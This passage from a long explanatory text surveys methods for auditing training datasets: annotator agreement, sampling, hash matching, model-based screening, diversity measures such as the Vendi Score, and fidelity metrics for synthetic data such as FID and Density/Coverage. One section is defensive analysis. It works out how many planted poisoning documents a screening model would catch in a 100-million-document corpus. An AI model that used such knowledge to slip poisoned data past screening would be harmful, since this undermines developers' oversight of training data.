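The arithmetic so far treats each item as plainly defective or plainly sound. In practice, two inspectors often reach different verdicts. The simplest measure of this is the share of items on which they agree, but that share can be high by chance when defects are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each inspector had given the same number of each verdict, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

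Suppose two inspectors read the same 100 documents, each flags five as defective, and only one document is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is only 0.16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a real case in which three language models judged medical answers. All three put nearly every answer in the same category but disagreed about which answers were the exceptions.

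Agreement between people is often modest. Northcutt and colleagues' experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each label and initially agreed on 77% of the images. In the survey of dataset papers, most values of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, were below 0.67, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports agreement close to zero or negative between two rounds of human ratings for translations from English into Hindi and Thai.

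Lack of expertise makes the problem worse. Where Kreutzer and colleagues had no speaker of a language, volunteers used dictionaries and internet searches. To test how well this worked, the researchers had non-speakers relabel some of the data that speakers had already labeled. On CCAligned, a collection of paired translations, the non-speakers chose the same one of six labels 66% of the time. When the only choice was between correct and incorrect, they agreed with the speakers 79% of the time, with agreement ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that good audits don't require proficiency. That is reasonable for spotting a corpus with no usable text, but an inspector who is wrong a fifth of the time can't distinguish a 2% defect rate from a 5% one.

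Reading more items doesn't correct an inspector's mistakes. An inspector who catches 80% of defective items but wrongly flags 5% of good ones will report a defect rate of nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%.

### Omissions that no sample shows

Even a perfect inspector can only judge what is in the dataset. Interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues describe eye-disease models that were trained on images without dust and failed on dusty ones. Someone who inspected every training image would have found each one clear and might have counted that as a strength.

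An auditor can confirm a suspected omission by inspecting a sample. If they look at 3,000 random images and none has dust on it, then dusty images probably make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. But the auditor has to think of checking for dust first, and can't learn from the images how common dust is in clinics.

It also matters who answers, as with the vaccine surveys. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. This is much weaker evidence if 10% of residents answered than if 99% did. In a large city, the rule of three would give a very low upper bound on the burglary rate either way, but only for the kinds of people who answered.

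### Sampling by group and matching known items

Sampling each group in a dataset separately makes it easier to check rare kinds of data. A random line from mC4 has a 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, where the quality is nearly perfect. A language that supplies one line in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100 lines. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore sampled each language separately. On average, 72% of the lines in a language were correct, but the figure rose to 93% when they weighted the languages by size. Someone who saw only the second figure would miss the broken corpora. Auditors need to know the groups in advance to use this method, and they can't isolate 250 planted documents with it unless those documents share some recorded trait.

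Hash matching checks every item instead of a sample. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of text and looks it up in a list of hashes of known unwanted material. The company Essential AI used a form of this on the datasets it tested in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), to remove text that overlapped with nine sets of test questions. Its program compared runs of 13 words using a compact table called a Bloom filter, which never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one. Hash matching can miss reworded questions and anything that isn't on the list, such as a newly written poisoned document.

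### Having models read everything

Language models can now assess every document in a corpus, including text they were not trained on. Essential AI labelled all 23.6 billion documents in its web corpus by subject, type of page, quality and other properties. A large model labelled a set of examples, and a small one with half a billion parameters learned to imitate it. The small model came within 3% of the large one on a measure of agreement with other annotators. Labelling the corpus took about 90,000 hours of processor time, or 0.014 seconds per document.

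Reading every document eliminates sampling error, but the reader can still make mistakes. Suppose a program screens the corpus of 100 million documents, catches 90% of the 250 planted ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 225 planted documents and about 100,000 harmless ones. To have a 95% chance of finding a planted document, an auditor would then need to read only about 1,300 flagged documents, instead of 1.2 million random ones. Deleting everything flagged would remove about 0.1% of the corpus and leave 25 planted documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of harmless documents, it would flag about five million, and only about one in 22,000 flagged documents would be planted.

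Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers must commit to their documents before the defender inspects them. The advantage is smaller if the attackers can guess which program the defender will use.

The error rates of automated readers depend heavily on the task. In 2021, Kreutzer and colleagues used language-identification software to filter their worst corpora. This raised the median share of text in the right language from 14% to 44%, but discarded most of the good text. Language models have done better on clear-cut tasks. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini judged whether answers to mathematics problems were correct by comparing them with reference answers. It agreed with human judges on 91 to 95% of the items, depending on the problem set.

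Language models agree less with people on tasks that need more interpretation, though often at least as much as people agree with each other. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which examines how research papers describe their annotators, two people extracted the same information 79.2% of the time, and the best of six language models agreed with the reference answers 79.9% of the time. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither people nor models agreed well enough when judging evaluative language, such as praise and criticism, for their labels to be reliable training data.

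Results also depend on the choice of model. In the study of medical answers, three models given identical instructions differed significantly. Llama accepted nearly every answer on two of the criteria, while Olmo and Qwen accepted fewer. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, lists cost, invented content and weak evaluation among the remaining problems.

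Models can also help auditors check the human inspectors. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features mentioned in adverts, a language model repeated all 5,440 human checks. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 between the model and the people and 0.64 between people. Two sets of annotations, 30 records in all, agreed very poorly with the model. These annotators often linked unrelated features, such as matching "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. The researchers reviewed every affected record by hand and confirmed that the annotators had misread the task. They needed this review because low agreement with a model can also mean that the model is wrong.

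Someone still has to check the automated reader by inspecting a sample. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training*, recommend that people inspect subsets of the data to verify automatic quality scores. If auditors read 3,000 random documents that a screening program has passed and find nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of the passed documents could still be defective, or about 100,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million.

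## Tests of metrics computed from the dataset alone

Reading items one at a time can reveal faulty ones, but not properties of the whole collection, such as how varied it is or which words tend to occur together. In *Measuring Data*, Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should measure these properties routinely, much as an engineer records an object's length and weight. They point out that the compilers of an early collection of English, published in 1967, chose documents to reflect the mix of written English. Measurement fell behind as datasets grew.

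They sort existing measurements into five kinds:

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two items or distributions are | The number of single-character edits that turn one word into another |
| Density | How tightly items are packed together | The number of items per unit of volume in an embedding space |
| Diversity | How varied the items are | The number of distinct words relative to the total |
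| Tendency | Typical values and their spread | Average sentence length |
| Association | Which things occur together | How much more often "woman" appears with "smile" than chance would predict |

Developers could use these numbers to choose between sources while collecting data, to document a finished dataset, or to study a model's output. The numbers can also help them find faults. For example, in ordinary text the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on (Zipf's law). A group of items that departs from this pattern may contain leftover web-page code. But none of the five properties is fidelity, and developers can't establish fidelity by any calculation on the data alone.

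Mitchell and colleagues require a measurement to come from the data's own composition, but concede that many of their examples also depend on an outside model. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so its value depends on which model is used. Two datasets can be compared on such a measure only if the same model scored both, and any bias in that model affects both scores.

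### Diversity and the Vendi Score

Among the diversity measures in the catalogue is the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*. They adapted it from ecology, where a forest with ten equally common species has a diversity of ten, and a forest with ten species but one dominant tree has a diversity closer to one. A dataset often has no species to count, so the Vendi Score uses similarities instead. The user supplies a function that gives each pair of items a similarity, with 1 for identical items. These similarities fill a table *K* with *n* rows and *n* columns. The eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ of *K*/*n* are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and each is the share of the data's variation along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

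$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Take four items that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, their entropy is log 2, and the score is 2, which means the dataset is as diverse as two completely different items. If items from different pairs had a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues would be ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score would fall to 1.75. Four identical items would score 1, and four completely different ones would score 4.

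Friedman and Dieng tested the Vendi Score mainly on the output of generative models. One model of molecules produced clusters of exact or near duplicates. The usual measure, average dissimilarity, ranked it among the most diverse models because most pairs of its molecules were different, but the Vendi Score ranked it last. Friedman and Dieng also compared two image generators that each produced all 1,000 kinds of image in their training data. The generators tied on the number of kinds, but their Vendi Scores were 747 and 867, against 944 for the original data.

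However, pure noise can get close to the maximum score. Suppose each item is an image of random static with a million pixels, and similarity is the correlation between the pixels of two images. Unrelated static images have correlations of around 0.001, so 1,000 of them would score above 999 out of a possible 1,000. Photographs would score lower because many contain similar skies, faces and walls. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge this and advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) adds a quality rating for each item to the formula, but somebody has to supply the ratings.

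The score also depends on how much weight rare items get. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises it to a family of scores with an adjustable order, *q*, where *q* = 1 gives the original. For a dataset of 90 identical blue diamonds and 10 identical yellow squares, with no similarity between the two shapes, the score is 1.90 at *q* = 0.1, 1.38 at *q* = 1 and 1.11 when *q* is infinite. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

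Even at a fixed order, the score can move the wrong way. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three requirements for any diversity measure of a fixed number of items:

1. Moving items further apart must raise it.
2. Replacing a duplicate with any new item must raise it.
3. Small changes in distance must not make it jump.

None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined meets all three requirements. In their counterexample for the Vendi Score, the three items are arrows pointing in different directions, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Turning the third arrow further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The formula treats opposite arrows as if they pointed the same way, so two arrows count as less varied as they approach opposite directions. Average distance fails because, for 16 points in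 a square, it is highest when four points sit on top of one another in each corner and the rest of the square is empty. The two researchers constructed two measures that meet all three requirements, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

### Volume and the value of a copy

Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, proposed pricing data without a test set, using a measure of volume similar to geometric diversity. Each item is again an arrow in space, given by a list of *d* numbers. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, gives the formula as

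$$\mathrm{Vol}(X) = \sqrt{\det\left(\sum_i x_i x_i^{T}\right)}$$

With two items in two dimensions, this is the area of the parallelogram that has the two arrows as sides. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an area of 1, while the nearly identical arrows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) give an area of only 0.1.

The formula overvalues copied data. Duplicating every item doubles the sum inside the determinant, which multiplies the volume by 2 to the power of *d*/2, where *d* is how many numbers describe each item. With ten numbers per item, a seller could make a dataset look 32 times as valuable by copying it once. Xu and colleagues therefore use a modified volume that divides the space into small cells and limits how much repeated items in one cell can add. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes this version as having a theoretical guarantee against replication. The user still has to choose the cell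 size. If the cells are too small, a seller can evade the limit by changing each copy slightly, and if they are too large, items that differ count as repeats.

Copying a whole dataset doesn't change its Vendi Score, because the proportions stay the same. But copying only the rare items raises the score. If someone copied the 10 yellow squares until there were 90, the score would rise from 1.38 to 2, even though the copies add no new information. A related determinant, calculated from the similarities between items, has the opposite problem, because a single exact duplicate reduces it to zero.

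Copies may also have some value. Just and Kang repeat the argument that replicas add no new information, which is right when a seller has pasted the same file twice. But fifty identical rows in a hospital's records could be fifty patients, and removing 49 of them would make their condition look rarer than it is. The rows look the same either way, so the score can't distinguish the two cases.

Volume has two further weaknesses as a measure of quality. Changing one column from metres to centimetres multiplies the volume by 100, unless the user first puts all the columns on a common scale. Volume also ignores labels, so scrambling them all doesn't change it. *OpenDataVal* reports that earlier work often blamed the missing label information for the method's poor results on downstream tasks.

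### Changing the model behind the similarities

For text and images, these measures usually rely on a trained model's embeddings, so researchers have tested how much the choice of embedding model matters.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on datasets whose order by diversity was known. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets of 10,000 items in which only that component changed. They used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether each measure put the five in the right order. The correlation is 1 if the order is fully correct and 0.9 if two neighbours are swapped.

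Six measures averaged at least 0.9 for all three components on simulated points, with little variation between runs, but none did so on sentences from Wikipedia. On disparity, a determinant measure similar to volume fell from 1.00 on the simulated points to 0.24 on Wikipedia. Averaged over the components, the best results on Wikipedia were 0.88 for graph entropy, which measures how evenly spread the distances between items are, and 0.85 for a measure of scatter within clusters. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Average distance, the most common choice in earlier research, did about half as well on Wikipedia as on the simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. No measure responded to only one component, so it is impossible to tell from a rise in the score alone what has changed.

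Some of the drop may come from the benchmark. Su and colleagues used each article's topic as a stand-in for the meaning of its sentences, but in a check of 750 sentences, 17.9% did not support their topic. This noise was similar across the levels, so it probably made the results less clear without biasing them toward either end of a sequence.

Su and colleagues then tried other embedding models. Average distance was weak on variety and balance with their first model, reasonable on both with the second, and strong only on balance with the third. Graph entropy's correlation for disparity fell from 0.80 to 0.50 with the second model. A fourth model, trained to represent writing style, predictably couldn't be used to measure variety of subject matter.

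*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports much better agreement. It ranks methods of generating ideas by Vendi Score under five text-embedding models. The main model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the other four, and the same method came first under all five. The embedding models all represent meaning, and the comparison covers one set of prompts and one language model, so the result is good evidence for that comparison but little evidence about datasets in general.

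*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* covers a wider range of representations. Its researchers calculated Vendi Scores for subsets of PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital, in three ways. They compared raw pixels, counts of the directions of edges, and embeddings from Inception, a network trained on ordinary photographs. They also trained models on each subset to detect pneumothorax, the collapsed-lung condition, and tested them on held-out X-rays from the whole collection:

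| Subset | Vendi, pixels | Vendi, edges | Vendi, Inception | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 2.96 | **28.49** | 5.24 | 0.796 |
| Female patients | **3.09** | 27.46 | 5.19 | 0.762 |
| Male patients | 2.75 | 21.94 | 5.07 | **0.813** |
| Philips scanner | 2.87 | 23.50 | **6.07** | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 2.56 | 23.29 | 3.96 | 0.546 |

The three versions of the score each rank a different subset as the most diverse, although their rankings have correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Rankings can therefore correlate well and still disagree about which dataset is best, which is often what a buyer wants to know. None of the three ranks the male patients first, although their images gave the best model. The results clearly show that the representation matters, but they are weak evidence about training because there are only five subsets, with very different numbers of pneumothorax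 cases in each.

The rankings disagreed more on altered images of handwritten digits. A set of thickened digits scored lowest of nine sets when the researchers compared pixels and highest when they compared edges. Thick strokes cover many of the same pixels, but their edges can still point in many directions. Both results are valid, so the user has to decide which differences matter.

An embedding model can also hide the problem of noise. A network trained on photographs might place all images of static close together, which would give them a low Vendi Score. That score would be more sensible, but it would reflect what the network had learned from photographs.

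### Why an easy dataset may be unfaithful

Separability measures use the labels as well. They estimate how hard it is to tell the classes apart, without training the final model. Ho and Basu (2002), in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, assembled an influential set of them. The simplest, Fisher's discriminant ratio, compares two classes on one feature:

$$f = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

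Here *μ* is a class's average and *σ* its standard deviation, so *f* is large when the averages are far apart and the classes are compact. For a dataset with several features, the measure uses the highest ratio. Another measure connects all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then calculates the share of items connected to an item of another class. A high share means the classes are mixed together.

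Ho and Basu found that real classification problems scored very differently on these measures from sets of points with random labels. Separability can therefore help detect labels that are unrelated to the data. However, Ho and Basu intended the measures mainly for describing which problems suit which classifiers, not for certifying datasets.

The made-up park from the first section shows the danger of using them this way. The 20 cells where rangers recorded snares are the ones nearest their posts. Suppose these cells average 1 km from a post, with a standard deviation of 0.5 km, and the other 980 average 6 km, with a standard deviation of 2 km. Fisher's ratio for distance is then 25/4.25, or 5.9, which indicates an easy problem. Now suppose someone corrects the labels of the 80 cells with undiscovered snares, and their distances are distributed like those of the rest of the 980. The cells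 labeled as having snares would then average 5 km from a post, with much more variation, and the ratio would fall to about 0.09, making the accurate dataset look far worse than the inaccurate one.

Low separability is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the labels are wrong, that the dataset lacks a useful feature, or that the cases really are hard to tell apart. Removing the difficult cases would improve the score in all three situations, but it would make the dataset more faithful only if their labels were wrong.

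PadChest may contain a real example of misleading ease. The training set had about 43,000 images from each of two scanners, and pneumothorax appeared in 270 of the Philips images but only 36 of the Imaging Dynamics images. A model can therefore get some answers right by recognising the scanner. The test set had three pneumothorax images from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, and models trained on both scanners gave these an unusually low probability of disease. Models trained only on Philips images classified them better. Three images are weak evidence, but the researchers found a similar separation by scanner among the far more numerous healthy cases. A radiology resident they interviewed named scanners as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays, so the variety an expert would want also gave the model a shortcut.

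### Scoring a dataset with twelve classifiers

*A Novel Metric for Measuring Data Quality in Classification Applications* (Jouseau, Salva and Samir, 2023) proposes a metric with two parts, how easily the data can be classified and how well it resists damage. Scores run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The paper presents the metric as independent of learning models, expert knowledge and reference data.

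For the first part, they train twelve standard classifiers on the dataset, including decision trees, logistic regression and a small neural network, and average their accuracy, *A*. They then adjust for the number of classes, *c*, because guessing is easier when there are fewer. Their formula simplifies to

$$q_1 = \frac{c\,(1-A)}{c-1}$$

as long as the classifiers do better than random guessing, and *q*₁ is 1 otherwise. With two classes and an average accuracy of 84%, *q*₁ is 0.32.

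For the second part, they damage 5% of the training data and train the classifiers again. They do this separately for three kinds of error, namely missing values, outliers and "fuzzing", which adds partial duplicates. Let Δₑ be the average change in accuracy for error type *e*, ignoring changes of five percentage points or less. Then

$$q_2 = \min\left(\frac{10}{3}\sum_{e}\Delta_e,\ 1\right)$$

The idea is that small amounts of damage hardly affect good data, because the classifiers have plenty left to learn from. They hardly affect ruined data either, but *q*₁ is already high for such data. The final score is the larger of *q*₁ and *q*₂. Without a trusted test set, Jouseau and colleagues split the data at random 30 times and average *q*₁ and *q*₂ over the splits. Scores up to 0.3 count as good, scores up to 0.6 as medium, and higher scores as bad.

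They developed the formula and thresholds on three well-known datasets and tested them on five others, which covered spam, heart disease, the age of shellfish, varieties of dried beans and credit risk. They also made 150 damaged versions by injecting each kind of error at levels from 5% to 50%. Of the 35 datasets they expected to be good or medium, 33 scored that way. The fuzzed versions generally did too, and their scores barely changed. Of the 50 datasets they expected to be bad, which had at least 30% missing values or outliers, only 37 scored as bad.

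These results are less independent than they look, because Jouseau and colleagues graded the five original datasets by hand partly on average classifier accuracy, which also largely determines the score. Where the score disagreed with their expectation, they mostly used accuracy again to argue that the expectation had been wrong. For example, they reclassified nine heavily damaged versions of the shellfish data as medium because the classifiers still did well on them. The experiment shows that adding enough random errors usually raises the score, but it does not test whether the score detects errors that follow a pattern or cases missing from the dataset.

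Correcting the park's dataset could worsen its score. The rangers' entries are 98% "no poaching", so if all twelve classifiers always gave that answer, *q*₁ would be only 0.04. Damaging a few training examples would not change their answers, so *q*₂ would be zero and the dataset would count as very good. Corrected entries would record snares in 10% of the cells. Classifiers that still always answered "no poaching" would then be 90% accurate, and the score would worsen to 0.20.

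The claim of model independence fails in the first two senses set out earlier, and nobody has tested it in the third. The metric is not training-free, since scoring a dataset without a trusted test set takes 1,440 training runs (twelve classifiers, four versions of the training data and 30 splits). It is not model-invariant either. Jouseau and colleagues report a dataset, apparently the one on heart disease, that scores 0.34 with AdaBoost alone and 0.62 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which would make it medium or bad depending on the classifier. The average over all twelve is 0.42, but a different twelve could give a different average. Whether the metric is universally predictive remains unknown, because the experiments include no models outside the twelve.

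The other two claims are only partly true. No expert has to inspect a new dataset, but Jouseau and colleagues used their own judgement to set the thresholds (the 5% level of damage and the factor of 10). The metric works without a separate reference dataset, but then the test answers come from the dataset being examined, including its errors.

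## Tests of metrics that compare a dataset with a reference

Comparing a dataset with a second one can reveal some faults that are invisible in the first alone. Most research on these comparisons is about synthetic data, which a computer program generates, often to replace records that are private or scarce. *Metrics That Matter* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate synthetic data, defines its fidelity as its similarity to real data. Here, "real data" means a sample that somebody collected, which serves as the reference dataset. If the sample has faults, synthetic data with the same faults will score better than data without them, just as the model that reproduced the rangers' entries scored better than the one that flagged every snare.

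Many papers use "fidelity" to mean only how realistic individual synthetic items are. They have separate terms, such as diversity, coverage or recall, for how much of the real data's variety the items cover. A faithful dataset needs both properties, so "realism" is a clearer name for the first.

### Tables

Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, propose a measure for tables that needs no trained model. They split the real records at random into a training half and a holdout half, and give the generator only the training half. They then sort the values in each column into a limited number of categories. If *f*_T(*i*) and *f*_S(*i*) are the shares of category *i* in the training and synthetic data, the total variation distance is

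$$TVD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |f_T(i) - f_S(i)|$$

If 50% of the real people and 60% of the synthetic people are married, the distance between the two datasets on that column is 0.1. Platzer and Reutterer average this distance over all columns, then do the same for all pairs of columns and all sets of three. One of their test tables has 15 columns, which makes 105 pairs and 455 sets of three.

Pairs of columns matter because single columns can match while the relationships between them are wrong, as with the two hospitals whose totals were equal. Platzer and Reutterer created such data for comparison by replacing values with ones from other people's records. Checking three columns at a time can still miss a pattern that involves four, but checking all the columns at once is rarely feasible because almost every combination of values would appear in too few records.

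Two random halves of the same table differ a little. In the 15-column table, the distance between the halves is 2.7% for age. Platzer and Reutterer therefore divide the synthetic data's average distance from the training half by the holdout half's average distance from it. A ratio well above 1 means that the generator has lost information. They interpret a ratio below 1 as a sign that the synthetic data is too close to the training records. But the ratio also depends on the number of synthetic records. They generated 50,000 records from a training half of about 24,400, and a larger sample has less random variation. Even 50,000 new records from the same population, none of them copied, would give a ratio of about 0.86.

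They tested seven generators on four tables. The two with the best fidelity were synthpop and a product of MOSTLY AI, Platzer's company. Synthpop's data was closer to the training half than the holdout was, which suggests that it may have copied training records. A separate check supports this. For most generators, about half of the synthetic records were closer to a training record than to a holdout record, as one would expect by chance, but for synthpop the share was higher.

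This measure depends on the choice of categories but not on a model or labels. Like any check based on a random split, it cannot show who is missing from the original table.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

Images have no columns to compare, so researchers compare embeddings. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses the Inception network. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, explain that it treats each set of embeddings as a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) and calculates the distance between the two. If *μ* is a cloud's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes its spread in every direction, then

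$$FID = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where *r* stands for real, *g* for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

If each embedding were a single number, the formula would be the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose half of the real values are −1 and half are 1, while the synthetic values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The averages and standard deviations match, so the distance is zero, although the synthetic values are most common around 0, where there are no real values.

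The same thing can happen with images. *Cursive* (2026) describes work by Chen in which unrecognisable images got a better FID than real held-out images because they matched the reference set's averages and covariances. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) notes that the best image generators now appear to beat real validation images on FID. It proposes dividing a generator's distance by the distance for real validation images and averaging this ratio over six embedding models. Strong generators still do substantially worse than real images on this measure.

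The division is necessary because raw distances from different models have no common scale. *AdvFD* (2026) lists the distance for real validation images as 1.68 with Inception and 14.19 with DINOv2. A distance of 5 would be about three times the real images' distance with Inception, but about a third of it with DINOv2. The averaged ratio still depends on which six models are chosen, and it compares only averages and covariances.

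FID also depends on the number of images. *HistoFID* (2026) warns that FID is biased for finite samples and that the size of the bias depends on the generator, so the ranking of two generators can reverse for reasons unrelated to image quality. Inception also does not suit every kind of image. Achterberg and colleagues consider FID suitable for natural photographs but often misleading elsewhere. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) summarises research by Stein and colleagues, who found that even for photographs, Inception's embeddings match human judgements of modern generators poorly.

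### Precision, recall and their successors

A poor FID can mean that the images are unrealistic, that they lack variety, or both. In 2019, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed separate scores for the two problems, called precision and recall. Their method draws a ball around each real item, extending to its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic items that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real items that fall inside at least one ball drawn around a synthetic item, extending to its *k*-th nearest synthetic neighbour.

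Suppose the real items are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and *k* is 1. The balls around the first four have a radius of 1. The nearest neighbour of 100 is 3, so its ball has a radius of 97 and covers everything from 3 to 197. A synthetic point at 50 therefore counts as realistic, although the closest real item, 3, is 47 away. A dataset containing only 50s would have a precision of 100%.

Naeem and colleagues proposed Density and Coverage to reduce the influence of such outliers. For *N* real items *x*ᵢ with balls *B*ᵢ, and *M* synthetic items *y*ⱼ,

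$$\text{Density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i : y_j \in B_i\} \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : B_i \text{ contains some } y_j\}$$

Here # means "the number of". With *k* = 2, the radii in the example become 2, 1, 1, 2 and 98. A synthetic point at 50 is in one ball and scores 0.5, while a point at 1.5 is in four and scores 2. The outlier now matters less, but one point's high score can offset another's low score. A synthetic dataset of the points 1.5 and 300 has a Density of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, which is also the expected score when the real and synthetic distributions are identical.

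Coverage draws balls only around real items, so a synthetic outlier can't inflate the score by having a huge ball. But the single synthetic point at 1.5 is inside the balls around the real items at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it alone gives a Coverage of 80%.

Alaa and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with α-precision and β-recall. For tables, they train a neural network on the real data to place similar items close together inside a sphere. They then find the smallest ball that contains a fraction *α* of the real items, and calculate *P*_α, the share of synthetic items inside it. If the two datasets match, *P*_α equals *α* whatever the size of the ball. The overall score is

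$$IAP = 1 - 2\int_0^1 |P_\alpha - \alpha|\,d\alpha$$

If every synthetic item were so typical that it lay at the centre, *P*_α would be 1 throughout, the integral would be ½ and the score would be 0, although ordinary precision could be perfect for the same data. β-recall takes the most typical fraction *β* of the synthetic items and counts the real items near at least one of them. Both scores depend on how the network was designed and trained.

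### Twelve metrics and thirty tests

Each new pair of metrics fixed some known failures, but it was unclear whether the fixes caused others. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs on the same problems. They began with six requirements for a metric:

1. It measures something useful or easy to interpret.
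2. It has few settings, and their effects are clear.
3. It needs no more real data than people usually have (they chose 1,000 items as the limit).
4. It has clear upper and lower bounds.
5. Irrelevant changes, such as a switch from metres to centimetres, don't affect it.
6. It is fast enough to compute.

They checked the first five with artificial data for which the right answer is known. In one check, the real and synthetic data are bell-shaped clouds of 1,000 points each, and the synthetic cloud moves across the real one. The score should be close to 0 when the clouds are far apart and close to 1 when they coincide. To pass, a metric has to behave correctly in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Other checks add an outlier, remove clusters or change the number of points. The 15 checks give 30 pass-or-fail results for each metric, because many checks test more than one requirement.

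| Pair of metrics | Realism metric, passes out of 30 | Diversity metric, passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall (the 2019 version) | 11 | 9 |
| Density and Coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover (a ball must contain several items to count) | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall (the lower of two versions) | 10 | 9 |
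| Probabilistic precision and recall (a probability replaces "inside" or "outside") | 13 | 10 |

The metrics passed 136 of the 360 tests, or 38%. All twelve failed to respond properly when one column was completely different and many others were the same, because one column among many barely changes the distances between points. With 1,001 columns of standard bell-curve data, two random points are typically about 44.7 apart. Shifting one column of the synthetic data by six standard deviations makes it almost entirely different from the real column, but only raises the typical distance between a real and a synthetic point to 45.1.

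None of the metrics could reliably distinguish whole numbers from fractions either, although most of these failures involved very fine rounding. Dataset size also affected every metric. In one check, the two datasets fill cubes that share a fifth of their volume, so the score should settle near 0.2 as points are added. When both datasets grew, no metric had settled by 1,000 points.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that all the metrics are flawed and that none can show whether a dataset is good in absolute terms. For example, an integrated α-precision of 0.5 was about the best possible score in 64 dimensions but indicated bad data in fewer dimensions. Density reached about 200 in some high-dimensional checks, although identical distributions score 1. They still consider the metrics useful for comparing generators, if users choose metrics that can detect the faults they care about.

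They also answer three objections. The first is that artificial data is unrealistic. They reply that it isolates one fault at a time, and that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They accept this, but point out that every metric failed so many checks that removing a few would not make any metric acceptable. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, but worry that real data may contain several of these problems at once, and that any one of them could make a score meaningless.

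These are good answers, but the exact counts deserve less weight than the overall pattern, because the tests overlap and missing a target by slightly more than 0.05 counts the same as missing it completely. Chance also affects the results. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) reran the benchmark with the original code, and seven results changed because the program used different random numbers.

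### Two attempts to do better

Salvy and colleagues reran the benchmark to test their revisions of Density and Coverage. Clipped Density limits each ball's radius to the median radius and each item's score to 1. In the example with *k* = 2, the radius of the ball around 100 shrinks from 98 to 2, so a synthetic point at 50 scores zero. The dataset of 1.5 and 300 scores 0.5 instead of 1, before a final rescaling. Clipped Coverage counts the synthetic items in the ball around each real item, up to a limit of *k*, instead of only checking whether there is at least one.

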